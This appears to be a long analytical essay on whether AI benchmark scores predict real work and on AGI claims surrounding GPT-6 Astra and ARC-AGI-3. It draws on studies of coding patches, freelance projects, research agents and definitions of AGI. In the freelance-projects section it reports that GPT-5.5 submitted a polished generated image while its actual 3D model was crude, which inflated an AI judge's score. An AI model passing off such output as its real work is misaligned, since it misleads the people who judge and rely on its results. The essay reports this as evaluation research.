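When a model does well on a test but badly at work, weak adaptation is only one possible reason. The model may be bad at the task, or it may lack context or access, such as the company's rules or the right password. The test may also be faulty, making the score misleading. Researchers can check for missing context by supplying it, and for a faulty test by asking experts to grade the same work again. Weak adaptation is the likely cause if the model has what it needs, the grading is fair, and the model still persists with an approach that has visibly failed,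 as some agents did in the AGNI study.

### A sepsis alarm at new hospitals

Hospitals faced this problem before language models were widely used. Epic, a leading American maker of patient-record software, sells a tool that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers often rate such tools by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the tool gives a higher risk score to a patient with the condition than to one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

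Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

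Later studies helped explain the result. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the tool's accuracy varied widely among nine hospitals in one network, and was worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. Kamran and colleagues (2024) showed that the tool's measured accuracy depended heavily on the timing of the predictions. The AUC was 0.87 for predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 for only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture.

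Epic's sepsis tool had apparently relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so it was less reliable at new hospitals. A test that gives credit for late warnings would also make it look more useful than it was. Epic redesigned the tool in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and succeeds if the patch passes the automated tests. In March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, reported how people who maintain such projects judged such patches (METR, 2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written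 each patch.

Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept.

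Some of the rejected patches did not fix the problem, and some broke other parts of the program. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude 4 Opus passed more of the automated tests than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted few more of its patches because many of the additional passing ones were poor. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in the quality of its patches.

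METR found that maintainer approval rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. This is only weak evidence of a widening gap, because the difference shrinks to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12, when only the leading models are counted. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the gap may have changed since then.

These results mostly support the explanation that the test is faulty, because the automated tests don't check quality and sometimes pass code that doesn't work. Missing context probably contributed too. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The study provides little evidence about adaptation, since the models couldn't respond to a maintainer's objections.

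Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote many of them to check one particular change, so they may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR looked for this in a small sample of failed patches and found it in only one of 27 problems, but the sample covered three of the benchmark's 12 projects.

### Developers working with and without AI

METR had already tested whether AI tools help programmers work faster. According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in early 2025, on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Leading models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, yet tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2%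 to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR (2026) reported on a follow-up that began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

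METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part.

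Developers' own estimates suggest much larger gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's trial found that AI was slowing developers down in the month the first estimate covers. Respondents were estimating value rather than time, so both results could be right, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

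METR's (2026) analysis of coding sessions shows a similar problem. METR used a language model to read 5,305 records of work by seven of its staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, but METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real benefit.

Missing context is a plausible explanation for the slowdown in 2025, because the developers knew things about their projects that nobody had written down for the AI. If this were the main cause, AI should help more on small or new projects, where there is less to know. Some of the new developers in the follow-up worked on such projects, but the new developers as a group saved less time than the original ones. The estimates are too uncertain to rule out the explanation, but they don't support it.

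### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced a test made up of 240 paid projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, including 3D design, architecture, video, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good.

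The best system at launch completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard. By July 2026, the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* included these scores:

| System | Automation rate (%) | Equivalent number out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus 1.0, at launch | 2.50 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33 | 20 |
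| Claude Fable 5 | 15.80 | 38 |

Better software accounts for some of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the three newest models had a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized each draft. The usual budget per project also rose from $30 to $50, and Claude Fable 5 had $150 because it costs more to run. Since Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had similar set-ups, the difference between 8.3% and 15.8% is better evidence that the models themselves improved.

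The organizers kept only projects whose files were complete, so missing context is probably not the main reason for the failures. Scale Labs found poor quality in 46% of the failed projects it analysed and incomplete work in 36%. Others had corrupt files or inconsistent work, such as a house that changed shape between two views. These findings come largely from earlier systems. Many of the failures suggest a simple lack of skill, and a model can be bad at 3D design, for example, without being slow to learn or adapt.

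The projects also show that models' current abilities are uneven. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they can't yet transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it. Their success rate doesn't fall on projects that take people longer, so the time a professional needs is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed.

Replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge would make the test cheaper but less accurate. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then used it on two newer ones. The judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than double the scores from human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice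 only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its errors were mainly in their absolute scores.

The human-graded projects still leave out much ordinary work. Scale Labs excluded physical labour, projects that require talking to the client, and work whose results take a long time to judge. Each project also starts afresh, so the index doesn't measure whether an AI retains what it learns on the job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect scores on this and two similar tests to rise as AI becomes more useful. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a whole profession.

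### Research questions without a known answer

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions that had no published answer. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting distribution shift in models that analyse tables of data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central question of each paper and wrote its own paper on it, which the original authors then graded as they would a conference submission.

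The agents had six days for each question, $3,000 for model usage, a separate computing budget and full web access. The researchers fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft, but the agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed problems on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the experiment, nine of eleven colleagues expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

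The original authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas were sensible and resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it stopped trying new approaches and wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it was looking for couldn't exist.

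Both agents repeatedly had an AI reviewer read their drafts. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human authors later criticized. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This agent used a real dataset with a natural distribution shift, whereas the first had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. It failed in much the same way, except that it spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper.

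The study is good evidence of weak adaptation. The agents detected that their approach was failing and had enough time and money to start again, but they didn't. A lack of access can't explain this, and neither can an automated test that measured the wrong thing.

Even so, the evidence comes from only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent couldn't report that it had no good answer. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or got stuck on an early idea. They also disclose that some of them were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control.

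### Long projects that models have completed

Models have completed some projects that are too long for most benchmarks. AI as Normal Technology reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that turns code in the C language into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the millions of lines of code in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Kirgis and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 built and released an iPhone app by itself.

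These projects required long stretches of work with little human help, but compilers and phone apps are familiar, well-documented kinds of software. An agent can also find many of its mistakes by running the program. The compiler and the app are therefore stronger evidence of skill and persistence than of an ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

In late 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, gave a less familiar task to a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which had not yet been released to the public. In his newsletter One Useful Thing, he describes asking it to turn a small programmable keyboard with a few lights, a knob and a joystick into a game console. As far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. The model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to use its lights and controls, and wrote six playable games on its first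 attempt.

Mollick also asked it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, with notes drawn from Auden's published criticism, and Mollick found no major errors. He estimates that the job would have taken people months. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was too childish. The model fixed these faults within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed them out.

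Fable 5.2 chose its own research question, found the data and wrote a paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. When Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, registrations rose by about 17%, with no comparable rise in later business activity. Mollick considers the paper better than he would expect from a second-year doctoral student, but not yet publishable. The paper is 182 pages long because the model answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues similarly responded to criticism by adding caveats.

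Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks its remaining weaknesses have more to do with taste and judgement than with simple errors. His account is one experienced user's report on projects he chose himself, without a human comparison, and nobody has fully checked the research paper. He also asked the model to start a business. It read public records from 201 local governments and designed a newsletter for equipment sellers. He stopped the project before launch because he worried that the newsletter would give customers too little for their money, so the model's ability to run a business remains untested.

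*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence of progress, based on more than 6,000 work tasks from a US government list of occupations and over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. Models had mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with few sudden jumps in narrow areas. This is consistent with the uneven results on freelance projects, because models can improve at every task and still be much better at some than others. The study also covered only tasks that language models can attempt in text.

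### Whether adaptation scores predict work better

Scores on ordinary benchmarks already predict each other well. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Four were economic benchmarks, meant to represent paid work or tasks involving tools. The main results come from 96 configurations (models at a given level of reasoning effort) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79.

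When scores rise and fall together, researchers use factor analysis to look for a smaller number of underlying abilities. Zhu found that a single general factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. A model's scores on academic questions therefore reveal much about how it will do on tests designed to resemble work.

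Zhu then predicted each economic score from the other 11 benchmarks. The average squared error was only 0.037 lower with three factors than with one, on a scale where the scores have a variance of 1. More detailed information about a model's abilities may therefore help slightly in predicting its economic scores, but with another family of prediction methods, one factor predicted better than three. Zhu predicted only benchmark scores, so the study doesn't show how well any of them predict results in a real company.

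Release date complicates all such comparisons. It accounted for about half the variation in Zhu's general factor, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. Any two tests that newer models do better on will therefore correlate, even if they measure unrelated abilities.

The same problem affects comparisons between ARC scores and freelance work. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rank in the same order on ARC-AGI-2 as on the Remote Labor Index, but the companies also released them in that order. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 both scored about half a percent, and scores that are all near zero can't predict much. GPT-5.5 scored 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index, partly with the help of better software. The July leaderboard for freelance work doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, whose much higher ARC-AGI-3 scores would allow a more useful comparison.

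*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compared results on the first two ARC tests with rankings on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Models with higher ARC scores were not always more popular. This is weak evidence against ARC's predictive validity, because people may choose an answer for its tone or layout, and conversations there usually require little adaptation. The comparison also predates the large gains of 2026.

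No published study seems to have tested whether ARC-type scores predict success at work better than ordinary benchmarks do. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, uses a method that could be applied to this question. It measures whether scores on these tests improve predictions of performance on other tasks when model size and scores on general tests are already known. It also makes predictions for whole model families left out of the original calculation, so that similarities between models from one company don't inflate the result. Common-sense scores were an uneven predictor. Corrected versions of the tests ranked models much as the originals had and didn't predict performance substantially better.

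Researchers can also predict whether a model will succeed at an individual task, even one that is new to it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rated thousands of test questions on 18 scales for demands such as reasoning, attention and subject knowledge. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. A model that can handle hard chemistry but only simple planning, for example, will probably fail a chemistry task that needs a complicated plan.

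Predictions based on these ratings were right about 88% of the time about whether models such as GPT-4o would answer a given question correctly. They were better than those from methods trained to predict success directly from the text of the questions, especially on new benchmarks. One of the scales rates how unusual a task is, so the method could help show when adaptation matters. But Zhou and colleagues tested it on benchmark questions with known answers and on models that are now old. Predicting success at a job would also require someone to rate demands that may only become clear once the work has started.

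Tests that resemble a job may predict performance better than tests of adaptation do. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Wan and colleagues, who built benchmarks for particular occupations and compared how well these and general benchmarks predicted scores on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. The occupational benchmarks did as well or better in most comparisons, though the study included only ten models.

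A fair test would give models from several companies two versions of the same freelance projects, one ordinary and one altered. In the altered version, the client would change the brief halfway through, or an unfamiliar program with a manual would replace a familiar one. Professionals would also do both versions, and human judges would grade all the work. If ARC-AGI-3 scores measure adaptation, they should improve predictions of performance on the altered projects more than on the ordinary ones, after researchers account for release date and general benchmark scores.

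## Whether passing these tests shows general intelligence

Even if a test predicted performance at work very well, it would not settle whether the systems that pass it have general intelligence. Someone who wants to draw that conclusion from a human-level score needs an argument like this:

1. General intelligence is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, about as efficiently as a human does.
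2. The tasks in the test are a fair sample of those skills.
3. The system succeeded by adapting to the tasks, and not because its developers had prepared it for them.
4. A system that scores as well as people on the test therefore has general intelligence.

The first statement is a definition, and anyone who defines AGI differently can reject it. The second and third concern construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its designers want it to measure.

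### The claims of September 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He thought the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment that everyone would recognise, but he said it hadn't happened that way.

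Three days after the launch, Nvidia's Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

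Huang's opinion can't have depended much on Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, every leading model scored below 1% on the test when it came out, and Huang had already said around then that AGI was here.

ARC Prize did not agree that Astra was AGI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch announcement that the model had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", and ARC Prize called the results meaningful progress towards generalization. But when it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had said that saturating the test would not prove AGI, and it repeated this in September.

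A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, reviewed the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). The review points out that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted. It compares Astra's results with many proposed tests, including Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which it has to do ordinary human jobs. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities these tests cover.

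The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra only helped formalize and check it. A correct proof would be evidence of what OpenAI can build, but weak evidence that Astra is generally intelligent.

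### Rival definitions of AGI

ARC Prize's definition concerns the ability to learn, whereas several others concern what a system can already do. The choice of definition therefore matters for a system that starts with few skills but can learn any job in about the same time as a person, and for one that already does most jobs well but can't learn a new one.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the claims about Astra have serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's own definitions. Astra's results on practical tests are mixed. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The evidence from real work showed that even high scores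 on such tests can overstate how much of a job a system can do.

In the Stratechery interview, Brockman said the real question was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. This standard is closer to ARC Prize's definition than to his own company's charter. When the interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, Brockman replied that it was a detail whether the memory was in the model's weights or in notes. The Continual-ARC results suggest that the difference matters, since updating the weights helped with new rules and notes mostly didn't, though the two methods used different material.

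Morris and colleagues (2023), at Google DeepMind, proposed levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their framework as separating depth (how well a system performs particular tasks) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can perform). A pocket calculator, for example, has great depth but almost no breadth. The framework also includes learning new skills among the tasks a general system should be able to perform.

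*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a psychological theory that divides human intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, stored knowledge, memory and speed. The researchers give an AI adapted versions of the tests that psychologists use on people, then combine its results on ten abilities into a score, where 100% means AGI. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57% (Fortune, 2026). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* identifies storing long-term memories as a prominent weakness of the models tested at the time. Nobody seems to have published a score for Astra, so the 57% is weak evidence about current models.

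*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) rejects AGI as a goal. It proposes aiming for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. It also proposes judging progress by how quickly and reliably a system gains new competence.

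The definitions would give these verdicts on the two invented systems:

| Definition | Learns any job as fast as a person but starts with few skills | Does most jobs well but can't learn a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Acquires any human skill about as efficiently as people | AGI | Not AGI |
| Outperforms people at most valuable work | Not AGI until it has learned enough jobs | AGI, if it beats people at those jobs |
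| Levels of depth and breadth | Low level at first | High level on many tasks, but with a gap in learning |
| Profile of a well-educated adult | Not AGI, because it lacks an adult's knowledge | Probably not AGI, because it can't handle new problems |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Meets the aim only if it can learn to surpass people | Doesn't meet the aim |

### Averages and gaps

The Hendrycks score raises a further question, which is how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate performance across all the abilities. It therefore replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages controlled by an exponent, p:

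Score = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores on the ten abilities, written as fractions. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more weight to the weakest abilities. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 10% on memory has an ordinary average of 91%, but it scores only 53% when p is −1. The paper plots the score over a range of values of p and uses the area under the curve as a summary, so that the result doesn't depend on a single value.

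Whether a single gap should matter so much is debatable. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to hold most jobs but still reason well and follow a conversation. Most people would call her intelligent but disabled. The lower score is more useful to an employer who wants to know whether a system can replace a worker, because a worker who forgets every correction is less than 91% as good as one who remembers them.

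ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests reasoning about new problems, so even a perfect score leaves most of the abilities in the profile unmeasured. Astra may still do well on the others. Its knowledge is obviously enormous, but long-term memory is the ability most in doubt.

### Whether people are general

Goldfeder and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If no person has general intelligence, matching people can't show that a machine has it. They argue that the brain can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Their example, described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards.

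DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already answered a similar argument by saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. This seems a sound defence of ARC Prize's definition, which mentions only skills that humans can acquire. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that a definition limited to human abilities isn't general at all. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "general". ARC Prize and Goldfeder and colleagues all want to measure how fast a system gains new skills, though Goldfeder and colleagues set a higher standard for how good it should eventually become.

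The definition is ambiguous, because "any skill a human can acquire" might mean any skill a typical person could learn or any skill at least one person has learned. On the second reading, no individual human has general intelligence. Most people, for example, could never play chess like Carlsen, however long they practised. The first reading is more sensible, but it makes the ordinary person the standard, so a system wouldn't need to match the best mathematician or negotiator.

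Other experts disagree about whether AI systems are already general. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks the first large language models were already general, though at a low level, because users could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do after reading far less. The two could accept every score in the ARC series and still disagree, because only Bach counts a model's pretraining against it.

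As Chen explains, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap concluded that people arguing about probability were using the word to mean both how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. They had been criticising each other's definitions even though they were defining different concepts. People also use "AGI" for different concepts. A company can say it has built AGI because its model learns new games quickly, and investors may take this to mean that the model can replace most workers.

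Carnap thought it made little sense to call such a definition right or wrong, but he thought some definitions were more satisfactory than others. Scientists stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower definition of fish was more useful in zoology, even though it departed from ordinary speech. ARC Prize's definition is useful for studying how systems learn, and OpenAI's is useful for studying employment. Someone who accepts ARC Prize's definition can therefore ask whether Astra meets it, as long as they don't use the answer to predict what will happen to jobs.

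### Whether the games are a fair sample

ARC Prize's designers invented short games with fixed rules and definite endings, and deliberately left out language and cultural knowledge. The games therefore do not represent the whole range of human skills in the way that a poll of a thousand people drawn from the whole population can represent a country's opinions.

These choices make the games easier to score and harder to solve from memory, but they leave out much of what people learn, such as riding a bicycle, calming an angry customer, playing the violin or bringing up a child. Some of these skills take years, and some have no clear point at which the learner has succeeded.

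Physical skills are perhaps the easiest omission to excuse. A surgeon who loses the use of her hands doesn't become less intelligent, and Chen deliberately sets aside differences in bodies and senses when comparing people with AI. But a robot may have good hands and still be slow to learn to fold a shirt. Tests of software alone can't show whether a system would learn such skills well if it had a body.

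The tests' omission of social skills is harder to justify than their omission of physical skills, because a system can negotiate by email without a body. Learning to negotiate with a supplier requires judging what he wants and what he thinks the sender wants. He may agree to a request the first time he receives it and take offence if the same email arrives again. ARC-AGI-3 games don't require such judgments, and in them the same action in the same position always has the same result.

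ARC Prize could reply that a test doesn't need to include every skill if they all depend on the same ability to learn. Psychologists rely on this idea when they test people with puzzles, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Zhu found a strong general factor in AI models' scores too, although much of it reflected newer models being better at nearly everything.

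The ARC series itself provides a check. All three tests are supposed to measure how well a system handles new tasks, so a model that matches people on one should at least come close on the others. ARC Prize's list of results, which runs to 20 November 2026, includes models for which this is clearly false:

| Test-taker | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
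| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5 | 83.9 | 72.44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 | 90.4 | 30.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| Average human tester | 60.2 | 66 | 48 (estimate) |

Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, did better than the average human tester on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but almost completely failed ARC-AGI-3. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3 come from public tasks. Still, anyone who had accepted ARC-AGI-2 as a fair sample of human skills would have had to call the model generally intelligent.

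Part of the spread in scores may come from differences in software. The list doesn't give the harness for each score, and it shows Astra's result with OpenAI's own memory features rather than its 62.7% with the standard harness. Inkling 2 Small might score higher with better memory. But people completed the games without special software, and the first two tests had not shown that this model would need it.

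By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had far outscored the average tester on ARC-AGI-2. A month later, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, on which no leading model reached 1%. That is a good reason to expect that systems that have now mastered ARC-AGI-3 will do badly on some other tasks that people learn easily. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that researchers would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

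### Whether the success came from adapting

ARC-AGI-3's format had been public for more than a year when Astra took the test, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra had practised on similar games. Its notes and low action counts suggest that it worked out the rules of games it hadn't seen, but they can't show how much earlier practice helped.

Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues showed in their studies of ARC puzzles that a correct answer doesn't prove that a model has grasped the intended rule. A high score on one kind of task is therefore incomplete evidence of understanding, even if the tasks are unfamiliar. Researchers could also test understanding in ARC-AGI-3 by asking a model that has won a game to predict the result of a move it never tried, or to design a new level that follows the same rules.

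Marcus objects more strongly in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. The piece introduces a longer version of a reply that he, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro wrote to a *Nature* essay claiming that AGI had arrived. He says such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. The title of the longer version adds that statistical approximation is not general intelligence.

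The point about flexibility is good, and evidence from freelance projects and open-ended research supports it. The point about statistical approximation is less convincing as an objection to this argument, because ARC Prize defines general intelligence by what a system can learn and how efficiently, regardless of mechanism. A statistical method that could learn every human skill as efficiently as a person would meet that definition.

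### Whether failing shows a lack of general intelligence

Lukas Donkers was the first game developer hired to work on ARC-AGI-3. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, he says that a saturated test wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that as long as the test remained unsolved, people could be very confident it hadn't.

Probability shows when this asymmetry holds. Bayes's rule gives the effect of a test result on the odds that a system has general intelligence:

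New odds = old odds × P(result | general intelligence) ÷ P(result | no general intelligence)

Suppose an observer initially gives a system a 20% chance of being generally intelligent, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a generally intelligent system would pass the test 95% of the time, and that other systems would pass half the time because they can prepare for it. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, and raises the chance to about 32%. A failure multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1, and lowers the chance to about 2%, so Donkers is right given these numbers.

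Now suppose that a generally intelligent system would pass only 60% of the time, because the software often hides information the system needs. A failure then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, and the probability falls only to about 17%. Failure is strong evidence against general intelligence only if a generally intelligent system would almost certainly have passed.

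In the first months of ARC-AGI-3, some of what looked like an inability to learn was trouble with memory or with reading the grid. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when run with different software. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored below 1% on the semi-private games but beat all five of the public games that researchers rewrote as text.

People also fail these games without anyone doubting their general intelligence. In ARC Prize's tests, people finished only 42% of the public games they started. Giving up on one game is very weak evidence against general intelligence. A model's score below 1% across 55 games is much stronger evidence, because an ordinary person would be very unlikely to do so badly on all of them.

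In the spring, it was therefore reasonable to conclude that the leading models, with the software they had, couldn't do something that many untrained people could. It was much less reasonable to conclude that such models would never do it, or that the weakness would take many years to fix. ARC Prize reported scores below 0.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and within months later models from the same two companies scored above 96%.

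The speed of the rise is hard to interpret. When the test came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. If he was right, the models became much better at learning within those six months. But a weakness that developers can fix so quickly may have been a narrow one, more like a missing tool than a missing kind of intelligence. Memory features account for only part of the rise, since Astra also did far better than OpenAI's previous model when tested with the standard harness.

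### The residual gap and the moving goalposts

ARC Prize says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. Its designers look for tasks that ordinary people can do and leading models can't, and build a test from them. When models close that gap, the designers look for another. They developed both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 this way.

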